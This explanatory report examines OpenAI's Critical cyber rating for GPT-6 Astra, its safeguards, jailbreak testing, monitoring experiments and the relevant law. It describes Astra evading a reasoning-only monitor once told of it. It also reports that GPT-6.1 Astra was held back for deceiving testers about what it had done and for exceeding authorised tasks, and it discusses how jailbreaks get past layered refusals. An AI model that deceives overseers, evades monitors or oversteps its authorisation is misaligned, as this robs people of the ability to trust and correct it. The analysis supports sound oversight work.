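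Outside testers produced more mixed evidence. Irregular found that Astra could attack browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through unreported flaws, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A model can qualify as Critical either by exploiting unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI cited the first criterion to explain Astra's rating, but it describes only two such systems in its account of its own expert tests. By that criterion alone, the rating was probably cautious. AISI's later test on a simulated company network supported the rating.

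The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. The Indian Express reports that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get access over the following days.

### What OpenAI required of a Critical model

Version 2 of the framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI published its specification on 1 September, in the same post as the rating. It wrote that the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards also had to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra took on its own, inside the company and after release.

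Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how strictly one reads it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI kept some smaller training going, and on 28 August, four days before it published the specification, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI says the new security requirements were in place by then, and it had not yet announced the Critical rating. But in biology, OpenAI had treated a model as having reached a level whenever it couldn't rule that level out. Under the same rule, it would have halted all development of Astra on 7 August until it had specified the safeguards.

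The specification covers the right threats but doesn't include a pass mark. AI Lab Watch had already made the same complaint about version 2 of the framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary because it thought some details could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but not the number of successful jailbreaks that would have stopped the release.

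OpenAI published a good deal of evidence on how the safeguards performed. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with 20 different tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would still have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also filters the model's output to block harmful answers, and it can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying.

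These layers help more when they don't fail on the same attacks. If the refusals and the filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% will if they miss the same attacks. In biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the filters to make shared mistakes less likely.

OpenAI also used about 200,000 hours of specialised chip time on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. Its searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four private groups also searched but found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. In biology, SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

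The evidence is weaker for harm that the model might cause on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that could read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring, but far fewer when OpenAI told Astra about the monitor. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught them all.

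This result is fairly reassuring because the monitor for public use reads both reasoning and actions. However, the attacks in the experiment were unusually obvious. The monitor also runs alongside the model rather than approving each step, so it may stop a harmful action too late. For some requests from outside software, it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work.

### One model, several levels of access

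The public version of GPT-6 Astra still has the ability that earned the model its Critical rating, and only safeguards limit its use. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, describes the public release as Astra without that ability, which is close to the truth for someone who uses the model normally. With ordinary access, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

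Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may also flag legitimate work. OpenAI accepted this at first because it would rather loosen the rules later than find out they were too loose.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its security version of Astra, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for work such as writing exploits and testing a company's defences. OpenAI also rated this model Critical, whereas it had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber only High. The Indian Express reports that the new model helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers.

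The argument for giving approved users such a model is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws and whether approved users keep their accounts secure. Anyone who took over one of those accounts would get a far more useful tool than the public version, so OpenAI added protections against stolen login details.

Anthropic also offers one model at two levels of access: Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for approved users. When it released the previous version, Anthropic argued that Fable gave an attacker no more help than its older model Opus 4.8. Others can check that claim by giving both models the same tasks. OpenAI instead claims that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is harder to check because OpenAI doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

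Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings are not comparable. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk and OpenAI put Astra in the higher of its two levels, but both companies decided to limit what the public could do with their models.

### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI has also held back a model because of its behaviour rather than a capability rating. In late September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised.

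Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting than earlier models.

This decision is good evidence that OpenAI is willing to delay a product because of a model's propensities. Propensities matter more when a model is highly capable, because a model that can break into well-protected systems can do serious damage by overstepping its instructions, even if no user wants it to.

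### Disputes over testing and reporting

Outside testers often get little time. AISI examined Astra's reasoning before the release but could not complete tests of whether the model could evade monitors while working as an agent, which is when it would have the most opportunity to do harm. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first said it couldn't rule out Critical. By comparison, about seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

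OpenAI responds that it continues testing after a release and has a team on call to deal with new weaknesses. This is reasonable for a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards at any time. It is less reassuring about harm that happens before anyone finds the weakness. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* also reports that Astra went through a voluntary White House review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that officials had not asked for changes to the safety measures.

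Companies don't always test the exact version they release. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a setting in which its o3 model does more computing for each answer, without a separate system card, arguing that the underlying model was the same. Critics thought the stronger setting needed its own tests, and they had a point, since extra computing can raise a model's scores. Two months later, OpenAI ran its biology tests for GPT-5 on the equivalent setting. In 2026, SecureBio's main knowledge scores for Astra came from a pre-release version.

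A company can also make a model look less capable by testing only a version that can refuse to answer. OpenAI guards against this with its second score, which counts refusals as right answers. Counting them this way raised Astra's score above the trigger only on the tacit-knowledge test. SecureBio instead leaves out the questions that the model refused. This assumes the model would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered, which may be wrong if it refuses the hardest ones.

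For three of the four Critical tests in biology, OpenAI also reported results from a version of the model without refusal training. That version did slightly better than the normal one on two tests and slightly worse on the third, so refusals probably didn't lower the normal version's scores much on these tests.

Outside testers usually see less than the company does. The four private groups that looked for jailbreaks could see which safeguard had blocked them, but OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. OpenAI acknowledges that this extra access makes weaknesses easier to find. The outside groups' failure to find a serious jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it would be with the same access. AISI was supposed to receive summaries of the model's reasoning through OpenAI's interface, but up to 80% were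 missing in some long hacking tests. AISI warned that similar gaps in ordinary use could undermine monitoring.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune reports that it also bans misleading statements about whether they have done so. Before releasing a new frontier model, the largest developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

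Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Neither law sets a test score above which a company may not release a model. California mostly holds companies to rules they wrote themselves, so the wording of a company's framework now has legal consequences. The Midas Project, for example, complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. If a company can defend itself by calling its own wording ambiguous, it has less reason to write clear rules.
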